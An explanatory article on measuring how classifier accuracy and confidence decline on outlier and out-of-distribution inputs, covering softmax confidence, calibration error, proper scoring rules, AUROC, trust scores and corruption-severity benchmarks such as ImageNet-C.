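# Measuring how a classifier's reliability declines on outlier and out-of-distribution inputs

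## Classifiers, confidence and inputs unlike the training data

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or the name of an animal for a photograph. Most classifiers also output a number, the confidence, that users read as the chance that the answer is right. Developers usually check accuracy and confidence on test data from the same source as the training data. In use, the classifier also receives inputs that are blurred, odd or of a kind absent from training, and its accuracy usually falls on those. Confidence may or may not fall too, which matters to anyone who acts on the answers without checking them. Testers measure these changes by plotting accuracy, confidence or some combination of the two against how unusual the inputs are, or against the share of inputs that are unusual. No single plot is standard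 and names vary between fields, so it is safest to describe a plot by its two axes.

### From an image to a confidence

The *Softmax Regression* chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning uses a classifier small enough to follow by hand. Its input is a grey image of two by two pixels, represented by four numbers, and its classes are cat, chicken and dog. For each class, the classifier has four weights and one offset. It multiplies each pixel by its weight, then adds the results and the offset to get the class's score, called a logit. A modern image network has dozens of layers before this last step, but the step itself is usually much the same.

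The scores are awkward to read. They can be negative, and they add up to nothing in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the score of class $k$. Suppose a photograph gets a score of 2.0 for cat, 0.5 for chicken and 1.0 for dog.

| Class | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Probability |
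|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.63 |
| Chicken | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.14 |
| Dog | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.23 |

The answer is "cat", the class with the largest probability, and that largest probability, 0.63, is the confidence.

The reason to treat 0.63 as a chance of being right is how the classifier is trained. Developers adjust the weights to reduce the log loss, which for each training image is minus the logarithm of the probability on the true class. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) recall the standard result that, in expectation, this loss reaches its minimum only when the output probabilities equal the true probabilities of the classes given the input. A classifier at that minimum would be right on 63% of the inputs to which it gave 0.63. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) add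 that this guarantee holds only with infinite data. With a finite training set, a large network tends to spread its scores further apart, because this can still lower the loss once it classifies nearly all its training images correctly. For example, if the photograph above does show a cat, its loss is 0.46. Doubling all three scores leaves the answer the same but raises the confidence to 0.84 and lowers the loss to 0.17. Guo and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why the average confidence of a 110-layer network was well above its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

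All of that concerns inputs like the training data. The log loss sums over training images only, so it does not constrain confidence on other inputs, and softmax can give them high confidence. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of −8, −9.5 and −9 produce the same probabilities as 2, 0.5 and 1, so confidence does not fall just because an image fits none of the three classes. Confidence can also rise because the scores are large. In the four-pixel classifier, with the offsets at zero, an image ten times as bright has scores of 20, 5 and 10 and a confidence of 0.99995, even if no training image is anywhere near it. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) illustrates the same effect with pictures of low-dimensional inputs, in which confidence keeps rising as the inputs move away from the data.

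Real networks show some of the bad behaviour in the four-pixel example. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and then fed it random noise. Its mean confidence was 91%. On characters in printed typefaces the mean was 92%, higher than the 86% it averaged on the handwritten digits it got wrong. Confidence was useless as a probability on these foreign inputs, but it was still fairly good for ranking, since a random test digit had higher confidence than a random noise image about 90% of the time. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* reports scores between 75% and 99% for confidence as a detector of foreign inputs, depending on the dataset and the network, and attributes them to biases in deeper networks that tend to lower confidence away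 from the training data. The bad behaviour is therefore possible but not inevitable, and the only way to find out how a particular classifier behaves is to measure it.

### Outliers, shifted inputs and new classes

An outlier is a single input that lies far from the training data by some stated measure. For a full-size version of the cat, chicken and dog classifier, trained on ordinary photographs, a hairless cat in a knitted suit would probably be an outlier. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Whether an input is OOD depends on its source, which a single picture may not reveal. If a veterinary clinic photographs every animal under an orange heat lamp, one of its dog photographs would hardly stand out from the training data, because a few training photographs have the same tint. A thousand orange-tinted photographs in a row would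 plainly come from a different source. The cat in the suit may be a rare but legitimate input from the training distribution, which would make it an outlier but not OOD.

In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) compare five related research fields and find that small differences in how these fields define their terms often confuse readers and practitioners. Outlier detection, for example, has no separate training set, so an outlier is an observation that differs markedly from the majority.

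OOD inputs differ in whether the classifier can be right about them. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons of them. It can still be right, because a cartoon cat is a cat and "cat" is one of the available answers. This is covariate shift, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines as a change in the distribution of the inputs while the distribution of labels given the input stays fixed. Blur, rain and a new camera also cause covariate shift. By contrast, a classifier that can only answer cat, chicken or dog will always be wrong about a photograph of a bicycle. Researchers mostly put new-class inputs like this under "semantic shift". *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two kinds of change as independent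 axes, so a cartoon of a bicycle would be far from the training data on both.

Testers can measure different things under the two kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, a right answer still exists, so accuracy is meaningful and a good classifier should keep finding that answer. On new-class inputs, accuracy is zero by construction, so only the confidence can be better or worse. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) therefore tested the two separately in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, and on new-class data they reported only quantities that require no true label. Readers also need to check which kind of shift a paper means by "OOD". Yang and colleagues note that most work on OOD detection covers only new classes, while robustness studies mostly deal with covariate shift.

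Some inputs are borderline cases of covariate shift. A photograph can be so blurred that nobody can tell what animal it shows. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), which simulates clouds and sensor faults over satellite images, calls its shifts covariate only to the extent that the label remains recoverable. Another borderline case is a new variety of a known class, such as a breed of dog absent from the training photographs, because its status depends on the classifier's list of classes. If the classes are breeds, the photograph is a new-class input. For the cat, chicken and dog classifier, the correct label is available, so the change counts as covariate shift even though the kind of animal has changed and the picture quality has not.

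In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) tested classifiers on new subtypes of familiar categories. In one dataset, the classifiers learned 25 broad categories of photograph from 383 subtypes, then had to sort 3,872 new subtypes into the same categories. For ResNet-50, a widely used image network, accuracy fell from 91.0% on familiar subtypes to 60.7% on new ones, while mean confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. Across all their datasets and networks, accuracy dropped by 7 to 40 points and confidence by 2 to 16. They also corrupted familiar images until ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it had on new subtypes. On average, the corruption lowered its confidence by 17.3 points, while the new subtypes lowered it by 9.9. Visible damage to an image therefore lowers confidence more than an unfamiliar kind of object does, even when both reduce accuracy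 equally. The variety of the training data seems to matter a good deal. Confidence stayed well calibrated on new subtypes of "dog", a category with 117 subtypes in training, and the classifiers were most overconfident on categories with few training subtypes.

### Calibration and its limits

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. In Guo and colleagues' example, if a calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, about 80 should be correct. The same match should hold at every other level of confidence. Testers summarise miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), which is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

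Calibration depends on both the classifier and the distribution of inputs. The "80 out of 100" is an average over the inputs in the test set, and it can hide large differences between them. Suppose that 90 of the 100 photographs are sharp and 10 are blurred, and that the classifier gets 78 of the sharp ones and 2 of the blurred ones right. Its calibration at this level is perfect, because 80 are right in total. If the same classifier is then given only blurred photographs of that kind, its confidence is still 0.8 but its accuracy is 0.2. A tester could not have seen this from the original calibration figure, but could have found it by splitting the test set into sharp and blurred photographs. Splitting the test set can't reveal a similar problem with cartoons or bicycles, because the test set contains none.

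Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence, divides all the scores by one constant that the developer picks on held-out data. Ovadia and colleagues found that it gave good calibration on ordinary test images but did not guarantee it on shifted ones, where the error grew considerably as the shift increased. Su and colleagues found that it cut ResNet-50's calibration error from 2.5 points to 1.4 on familiar subtypes. On unfamiliar subtypes, the error fell from 21.7 points but was still 17.8.

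Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image models from 16 families and found that the families with the best calibration on ordinary images also tended to have the best calibration on shifted ones. In some newer families, calibration worsened only slowly as the images deteriorated, which is evidence that calibration does not always collapse. These findings are a reason to prefer a well-calibrated model when choosing between several, but a correlation across models does not limit how far any one of them can go wrong. The four shifted image collections they describe also contain only classes the models were trained to recognize, so the results do not cover images of anything else.

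The correlation also doesn't seem to hold everywhere. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 pretrained networks, some trained on satellite or aerial images and most of the others on everyday photographs, each with a small classifier on top. On the two datasets where every network received the same plain colour images, the two groups had almost the same calibration error on clean data (0.023 and 0.024), which gave no basis for choosing between them. Under simulated cloud at severity level 3, the error was 0.44 for the satellite group and 0.25 for the general-purpose group.

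### More extreme inputs, and more of them

The plots in this field show how accuracy and confidence change as inputs grow more extreme, or as extreme inputs grow more common. To measure the effect of more extreme inputs on the animal classifier, a tester would blur a fixed set of photographs a little more at each step and measure again. The horizontal axis is then severity, meaning how far the inputs depart from the training data on a stated scale. To measure the effect of more common outliers, the tester keeps severity fixed and varies the outlier proportion π, say from no cartoons to all cartoons, with π on the horizontal axis.

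A classifier can look fine on one plot and bad on the other. Suppose it correctly classifies 95% of photographs and 40% of cartoons. If 1% of its inputs are cartoons, its overall accuracy is about 94.5%, and hardly anyone would notice a problem. If half are cartoons, its accuracy is 67.5%. A severity plot would show the weakness on cartoons at once, but not how much it lowers overall accuracy in use, because that depends on how many of the inputs are cartoons.

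Some loss of accuracy is expected on either axis and is not in itself a failure. The problem, according to Dymond (2021) in *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields*, is that classifiers too often make errors with high confidence. Ovadia and colleagues want uncertainty to rise as accuracy falls, so that a classifier that is well calibrated on ordinary data stays well calibrated on shifted data. As a working standard, confidence should fall at least as fast as accuracy. ResNet-50 falls far short of this standard on the new subtypes, where its accuracy drops by 30 points but its confidence drops by only 11.

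The words "at least" deliberately make the standard stricter about overconfidence than underconfidence. If confidence falls faster than accuracy, the classifier becomes underconfident, and the usual result is that a person checks some answers unnecessarily. If confidence falls more slowly, wrong answers get through with high confidence scores. The standard also assumes that the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy on ordinary inputs. A classifier that is overconfident on ordinary photographs can lose accuracy and confidence at the same rate and remain just as overconfident.

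New-class inputs need a slightly different rule, because the largest of three probabilities is always at least one third. The animal classifier has an accuracy of zero on bicycles but a confidence of at least 33%, so the best it can do is stay close to that minimum. With a thousand classes, the minimum is 0.1% and the problem mostly disappears. A classifier that returned one third for every input, including clear photographs of cats, would never break the rule but would be useless, so testers also have to check whether a classifier's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

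## Measures of reliability and how they disagree

The choice of measure can determine which of two classifiers looks better. Accuracy, calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones are different properties, and each common measure captures only some of them. In the formulas below, a test set has $n$ inputs, $c_i$ is the classifier's confidence on input $i$, and $r_i$ is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

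### Accuracy, the confidence gap and calibration error

Accuracy is the share of right answers, $\frac{1}{n}\sum r_i$. Users usually want to know it first, but it doesn't depend on confidence, so a wrong answer at 51% confidence lowers it as much as one at 99%.

Subtracting accuracy from mean confidence gives $\frac{1}{n}\sum (c_i - r_i)$, which is positive when the classifier is overconfident on average and negative when it is underconfident. This gap can hide errors, because opposite ones cancel. Suppose the animal classifier gives half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.6, and is right 75% of the time in both halves. Mean confidence is then 0.75 and the gap is zero, even though confidence is 0.15 too high in one half and 0.15 too low in the other.

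The expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this particular cancellation. The tester sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, usually of equal width, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, drops the sign, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its number of answers $n_m$:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

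In the example, both bins have a gap of 0.15, so the ECE is 0.15. The ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes separate indices for the two. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also give the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. A reliability diagram shows the gaps by plotting each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated classifier follows the diagonal. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap may come from a bin with very few answers.

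Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out within a bin. Suppose half the answers have a confidence of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.72, while the other half have a confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.98. In a single bin from 0.8 to 0.9, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.85 would give an ECE of 0.10. But narrower bins hold fewer answers, and chance alone then produces gaps. A perfectly calibrated classifier would show an average gap of about 0.10 in a bin of ten answers at 0.8 confidence.

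Without assumptions about how accuracy varies with confidence, no method can reliably estimate the two-class, squared version of ECE, however large the test set. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) restate this result in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*. If the classifier's probabilities cover an interval around 0.5, any estimator can be off by 0.125 on average for some distribution of data. In this worst case, accuracy varies sharply between almost equal confidences. It probably varies more smoothly in real classifiers.

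Their alternative, rankECE, doesn't use bins. It sorts the test inputs by predicted probability, multiplies the errors (outcome minus probability) of each neighbouring pair, and averages the products. The average is zero in expectation if the classifier is calibrated, and positive if neighbouring errors tend to have the same sign. The expected value of rankECE never exceeds the squared ECE, but it can be much lower when accuracy changes sharply. Binning is even less practical when testers check all the class probabilities instead of only the largest, because the number of bins grows quickly with the number of classes. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a second model that learns to correct the first one's probabilities.

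Even if ECE could be measured exactly, a low value would not show that a classifier can distinguish between inputs. Ovadia and colleagues point out that a classifier can achieve perfect calibration by returning the overall class frequencies for every input. If 60% of the photographs show cats, a program that answers "cat, 60%" for every photograph has an ECE of zero.

### Proper scores

The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood do penalise that program. The Brier score uses the whole list of class probabilities, while the negative log-likelihood uses only the probability of the true class. The Brier score of one answer is

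$$\text{BS}=\sum_k (p_k-t_k)^2$$

where $t_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The negative log-likelihood is the log loss from training, $-\log p_{\text{true}}$, computed on test inputs. The photograph with probabilities of 0.63 for cat, 0.14 for chicken and 0.23 for dog has a Brier score of 0.21 if it shows a cat and 1.01 if it shows a dog. Its log losses are 0.46 and 1.47. Lower is better for both. Some papers, including that of Ovadia and colleagues, divide the Brier score by the number of classes, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

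*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a score proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score and the log loss are strictly proper. For example, if an answer to a two-class problem has a 70% chance of being right, the expected Brier score is 0.42 at a confidence of 0.7 and 0.60 at a confidence of 1, so exaggeration makes the score worse. The expected absolute error, $|c-r|$, is also 0.42 at a confidence of 0.7 but falls to 0.30 at a confidence of 1, so it rewards exaggeration. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2019) notes that the best report under absolute error is always 0 or 1. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because it is the same for any confidence that leaves the answer unchanged.

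Proper scores also have faults. The log loss puts great weight on tiny probabilities. One image with a probability of 0.0001 on its true class adds 9.2 to the total loss, about as much as twenty images with 0.63. The Brier score, according to Ovadia and colleagues, is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events. Both scores also combine calibration with other properties in one number. The Brier score equals the unpredictability of the labels, minus how much the classifier's probabilities usefully differ from the overall class frequencies, plus miscalibration. A Brier score that rises with severity may therefore mean worse calibration or simply harder photographs, so it is better to plot accuracy and a calibration measure beside it.

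### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

AUROC measures whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but the probability behind it is easier to use.) Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(c_{\text{right}}>c_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}}=c_{\text{wrong}})$$

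A value of 1 means that some confidence threshold separates all the right answers from all the wrong ones, and 0.5 means that confidence distinguishes them no better than chance. The measure suits a classifier that can pass its least confident answers to a person, because which answers it passes on depends on how they rank by confidence.

AUROC depends only on how the inputs are ordered by confidence, so halving every confidence leaves it unchanged. Recalibration often does little to improve it. Temperature scaling, which divides the class scores by a constant, preserves the order exactly when there are two classes. With more classes it can swap some inputs, because the division affects an input with one other class scoring close to the top class differently from an input with many classes scoring far below it.

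A classifier with a high AUROC can still give many of its wrong answers high confidence. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, measured an AUROC of 91.5% for a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Yet a confidence threshold low enough to keep 95% of the right answers also let through 47.5% of the wrong ones. AUROC can also fall when a classifier improves. If retraining fixes all the low-confidence mistakes, the confident ones that remain are harder to separate from right answers.

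The meaning of an AUROC depends on which two groups it compares. In the digit experiment by Hendrycks and Gimpel, the 90% figure was for separating ordinary digits from noise, not right answers from wrong ones. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* that methods built to detect foreign inputs often do poorly at detecting mistakes on familiar ones, and vice versa.

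### Trust as a ratio of distances

Several measures with "trust" in their names measure different things. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proposed a trust score for a single answer, calculated by comparing the answer with the training data without using the classifier's confidence.

The preparation removes stragglers. For each training example, the method finds the radius that takes in $k$ examples of the same class (ten in the experiments). It then discards the fraction $\alpha$ of the class with the largest radii, since these examples lie in sparse areas and may be outliers. When a new input $x$ arrives, the method measures the distance from $x$ to the nearest remaining example of each class and computes

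$$\xi(x)=\frac{\text{distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}$$

Suppose a photograph lies at a distance of 2 from the cats, 3 from the dogs and 6 from the chickens. If the classifier answers "cat", the trust score is the distance to the nearest other class divided by the distance to the cats, or 3/2 = 1.5. If it answers "dog", the score is 2/3 = 0.67, and a score below 1 means that another class is closer than the predicted one. The score has no upper limit and is not a probability, so calibration error is not defined for it. It can use distances between raw inputs or between the numbers in one of a network's internal layers.

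Jiang and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions about the shapes of the classes and with enough data, a high trust score means that the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means that it probably disagrees. Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because even the best possible classifier makes mistakes where, for example, cats and dogs look alike, and the trust score can't be used to detect these mistakes.

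They tested the trust score on five small standard datasets with three kinds of classifier: a neural network, a random forest and logistic regression. For each percentile of the score, they plotted the share of right answers among inputs that scored above it. They also plotted the share of wrong answers among inputs that scored below it. The trust score beat the classifier's own confidence throughout. On a set of handwritten digits, its advantage shrank as they trained the network for longer and the network became more accurate. On larger image collections (MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers and CIFAR-10), the score gave little or no improvement, and they call the result on CIFAR-100 "essentially a negative result". To save time on those collections, they skipped the filtering step and compressed the internal layers to 20 dimensions.

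Corbière and colleagues repeated the comparison using the original code, and it came out worse for the trust score:

| Dataset and network | AUROC of confidence (%) | AUROC of trust score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| MNIST, small image network | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| SVHN, small image network | 93.2 | 92.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 91.5 | 88.5 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
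| CamVid street scenes, SegNet | 84.4 | 68.3 |

The last row is not quite fair, since CamVid requires a class for every pixel and the distance search takes so much computation that they could use only a small sample of pixels. The other image results are harder to dismiss. They explain them by saying that distances become less meaningful in spaces with many dimensions, which Jiang and colleagues had also found difficult.

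Later methods also consult the training data but use different formulas. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) objects that the ratio is hand-designed and cannot learn. It instead trains a scoring function on the neighbours and the classifier's output together, and reports better results than the trust score. For vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with written class names, Dong and colleagues average 16 training images of each class into a prototype. Their score is the ordinary confidence plus the input image's similarity to the predicted class's prototype.

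The ratio also ignores absolute distance, which matters for outliers. Distances of 200 and 300 give the same 1.5 as distances of 2 and 3, so a large trust score does not imply that similar training examples are close by, although *MACEst* (2021) treats it as a sign that they are. A photograph of a bicycle could lie far from every animal and still score well if one animal is clearly the closest.

### Trust as well-placed confidence

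Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020), in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*, use the word for something else. Their measures grade a classifier's confidence on a labelled test set, and they start from the idea that people lose trust in someone who is confidently wrong, and also in someone who is right but hesitant. The question-answer trust of one answer with confidence $c$ is

$$Q=\begin{cases}c^{\alpha} & \text{if the answer is right}\\ (1-c)^{\beta} & \text{if the answer is wrong}\end{cases}$$

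The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the reward and the penalty, and Wong and colleagues use 1 for both. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in the trust score.) A right answer given with 0.9 confidence then scores 0.9, and a wrong answer given with the same confidence scores 0.1.

The remaining measures summarise these values at different levels of detail. A trust density is the smoothed distribution of $Q$ for one class. The trust spectrum lists the average $Q$ of every class, and the mean of these averages, weighted by how often each class occurs, is the overall score, called NetTrustScore. *Where Does Trust Break Down?* (Hryniowski, Wang and Wong, 2020) adds the trust matrix, which shows the average $Q$ for each pair of predicted and true classes. Dark cells off the diagonal mark pairs that the model confidently confuses, such as street signs and switches for ResNet-50.

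They also split the trust density into right and wrong answers. In ResNet-50's plot for the monitor class, the wrong answers form two peaks. One is at very low trust, where the network was confidently wrong. The other overlaps the peak of the right answers, so confidence could not separate those wrong answers from the right ones. An average would have hidden both peaks. The two papers are inconsistent about whether they group images by predicted class or by true class, so readers need to check which grouping a plot uses. Each cell of a trust matrix is an average that may be based on very few images.

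Wong and colleagues tested four image networks on 2,500 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images. The confidence gap in the table follows from the other figures they report.

| Network | Accuracy | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | Mean confidence minus accuracy | Overall trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V1 | 64.5% | 0.839 | 0.515 | +7.9 points | 0.713 |
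| ShuffleNet-V2 | 66.1% | 0.839 | 0.502 | +6.4 points | 0.723 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 68.7% | 0.845 | 0.493 | +4.8 points | 0.739 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 0.887 | 0.565 | +5.2 points | 0.776 |

The trust score ranks the four networks in the same order as accuracy. ResNet-50 leads MobileNet-V2 by 6.9 points on accuracy but only 3.7 on trust, because ResNet-50 is more confident when it is wrong. MobileNet-V2 does better on the confidence gap by half a point, but that difference is too small to be conclusive with 2,500 photographs.

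The overall score has a more basic problem. With both exponents at 1, the trust of an answer is exactly 1 minus the absolute error $|c-r|$, which is an improper scoring rule. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns an average trust of 0.58 at a confidence of 0.7 and 0.70 at a confidence of 1. The score therefore rewards overconfidence on every answer that is more likely right than wrong, which is the opposite of its purpose. Wong and colleagues suggest raising $\beta$ for uses such as medical diagnosis, where confident mistakes do harm, but with $\beta=2$ a confidence of 1 still earns that answer the highest average trust. Brehmer and Gneiting's analysis of absolute error, published the year before, does not discuss trust measures but applies directly to this score.

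Follow-up work has mostly extended the measures to new uses. *Insights into Fairness through Trust* (2020) applies them to a small network that predicts credit card default, to look for groups of customers for whom trust is low. The trust matrix and the split densities seem useful for finding out where a classifier fails, and it matters little for this purpose that the average is improper, but the overall score is a poor basis for choosing between classifiers.

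### Where the measures disagree

Four imaginary two-class classifiers show how far apart the measures can come. The ECE uses ten equal bins.

| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC | Overall trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence always 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 when right, 0.95 when wrong | 50% | 0.47 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Confidence always 0.90 | 90% | 0 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
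| Confidence always 1.00 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.20 | infinite | 0.5 | 0.90 |

The classifier that always gives 0.50 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding its mistakes. The classifier in the second row is poorly calibrated, since its predictions at 0.95 confidence are all wrong, but flagging every prediction below 0.97 would catch all its mistakes. It could be the more useful of the two if a tester found that threshold on labelled data and the threshold still worked in use, which it may not on shifted inputs.

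The last two rows have the same answers and differ only in confidence. The Brier score and the log loss are better at the accurate confidence of 0.90, while the overall trust score is better at 1.00. The trust score also ranks the second classifier slightly above the first, whereas both proper scores rank the first higher. AUROC is the same at 0.90 and 1.00 because a constant confidence doesn't rank the answers.

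Plotting only one measure of reliability is therefore risky. Accuracy, a signed calibration measure and AUROC together cover most of what can go wrong. If only one number can be reported, a proper score is the safest choice.

### Labels and new-class inputs

Most of these measures need the true label of every test input, which testers have for a blurred copy of a labelled photograph but not for a live stream. On a test set made up entirely of new-class inputs, several of them collapse:

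| Measure | Labels needed | On new-class inputs alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | Always zero |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | Yes | Equals mean confidence |
| ECE | Yes | Equals mean confidence |
| Brier score, log loss | Yes | Undefined, as the true class has no probability |
| AUROC, right against wrong | Yes | Undefined, as there are no right answers |
| AUROC, ordinary against new-class | Only which group each input belongs to | Needs ordinary inputs for comparison |
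| Distance-based trust score | For the training data only | Computable, but compares wrong classes |
| Question-answer trust | Yes | A function of confidence alone, $(1-c)^{\beta}$ |
| Mean confidence, entropy | No | Defined as usual |

For photographs of bicycles, ECE, the confidence gap and mean confidence all give the same curve. Ovadia and colleagues instead show the distributions of confidence and of entropy. Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely (1.10 for three classes). The photograph with probabilities 0.63, 0.14 and 0.23 has an entropy of 0.90. Unlike confidence, entropy depends on whether the remaining probability is concentrated in one other class or spread over several.

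When new-class and ordinary inputs are evaluated together, the right-against-wrong AUROC is defined again, and every new-class answer counts as wrong. Its value then depends partly on the proportion of new-class inputs. If these are easy to spot, adding more of them raises the AUROC even though the classifier is no better at recognising its mistakes on cats and dogs.

Some researchers have built other scores for live streams without labels. Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer (2022), in *An Explainable and Actionable Mistrust Scoring Framework for Model Monitoring*, combine an input's distance from a sample of training data with its similarity to that sample, both measured inside the network. They compare a sliding window of recent scores with the scores of the training sample. Their score for single inputs reaches an AUROC of 73.9% on speech clips and 77.1% on recordings of brain activity when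 separating shifted inputs from ordinary ones. *TRUST* (2025) uses the same name for another score of single images. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the difference between the test and training distributions of this score. Such a relationship could help a tester estimate lost accuracy without labels, but only for kinds of corruption on which someone has already checked it.

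## Choosing outliers and ordering them by severity

Plotting reliability against severity requires a rule that orders inputs or test sets from mild to extreme. A tester can change ordinary inputs by known amounts, measure how far inputs lie from the training data, or sort unfamiliar classes by how confidently the classifier mislabels them. These rules can order the same inputs differently, and the resulting curve depends on the assumptions behind the chosen rule.

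### Changing inputs in known steps

The simplest severity scale is a physical quantity, such as rotation angle. A tester rotates every test photograph by 10°, 20°, 30° and so on, and plots accuracy against the angle. Every point on the curve uses the same photographs and labels, so any loss of accuracy must be due to the rotation.

Most corruption plots use numbered levels instead. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs at five severity levels each. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, covers noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as pixelation. Where they could, they varied the corruption within a level, so the fog, for example, differs from one photograph to the next. They also saved every image as a lightly compressed JPEG, which adds a slight second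 corruption.

The levels are steps in whatever setting controls the corruption, such as the width of a blur or the strength of the noise. Level 3 fog and level 3 brightness have little in common except the number. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an early image network. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate at level $s$ of corruption $c$, the corruption error is

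$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

An error then counts for less on a corruption on which AlexNet also had a high error rate, which makes it more reasonable to average over corruptions. But the formula sums over all five severity levels, so it can't be used to plot error against severity.

The levels of a single corruption can be uneven too. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured the change at each level with three similarity scores, which compare pixels, local structure and the internal features of a neural network. On these scores, ImageNet-C's levels were unevenly spaced, and some corruptions did not change steadily from one level to the next. They also found that the five levels of ImageNet-C's "Gaussian blur" don't match the five levels of another tool's.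 A sudden drop in a robustness curve may therefore come from a jump in the settings rather than a threshold in the classifier.

ImageNet-C's five severity levels also leave parts of the range untested. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) found that none of the dataset's defocus-blurred images scored below 0.2 or above 0.8 on its measure of visual change. The paper's own benchmark draws corruption settings at random from the whole range.

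Some newer benchmarks set severity levels by measurement before testing any classifier. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) required each of its six new corruptions to make the image less similar to the clean original at every level. The pixel similarity score had to be near 25 decibels at level 1 and about 12 to 14 at level 5. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, the typical pixel error therefore rises from about 14 at level 1 to between 51 and 64 at level 5. Even so, the new corruptions at level 5 were often harsher than the ones the paper took from ImageNet-C.

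Image statistics can be a poor guide to difficulty. *AegisBench* (2026) tests software that looks for people in aerial search-and-rescue images. At the highest severity level, its smoke and dust hazes leave almost the same contrast (0.0475 and 0.0489), but the same detector found 39% of the people under one and only 6% under the other. The levels are also not fitted to real incidents, so level 2 doesn't correspond to any particular fire.

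Level 4 of a corruption need not be twice as hard as level 2, and a steeper curve for fog than for blur may only reflect the settings chosen for each level. The safest approach is therefore to draw a separate curve for each corruption and compare classifiers at the same level of the same corruption.

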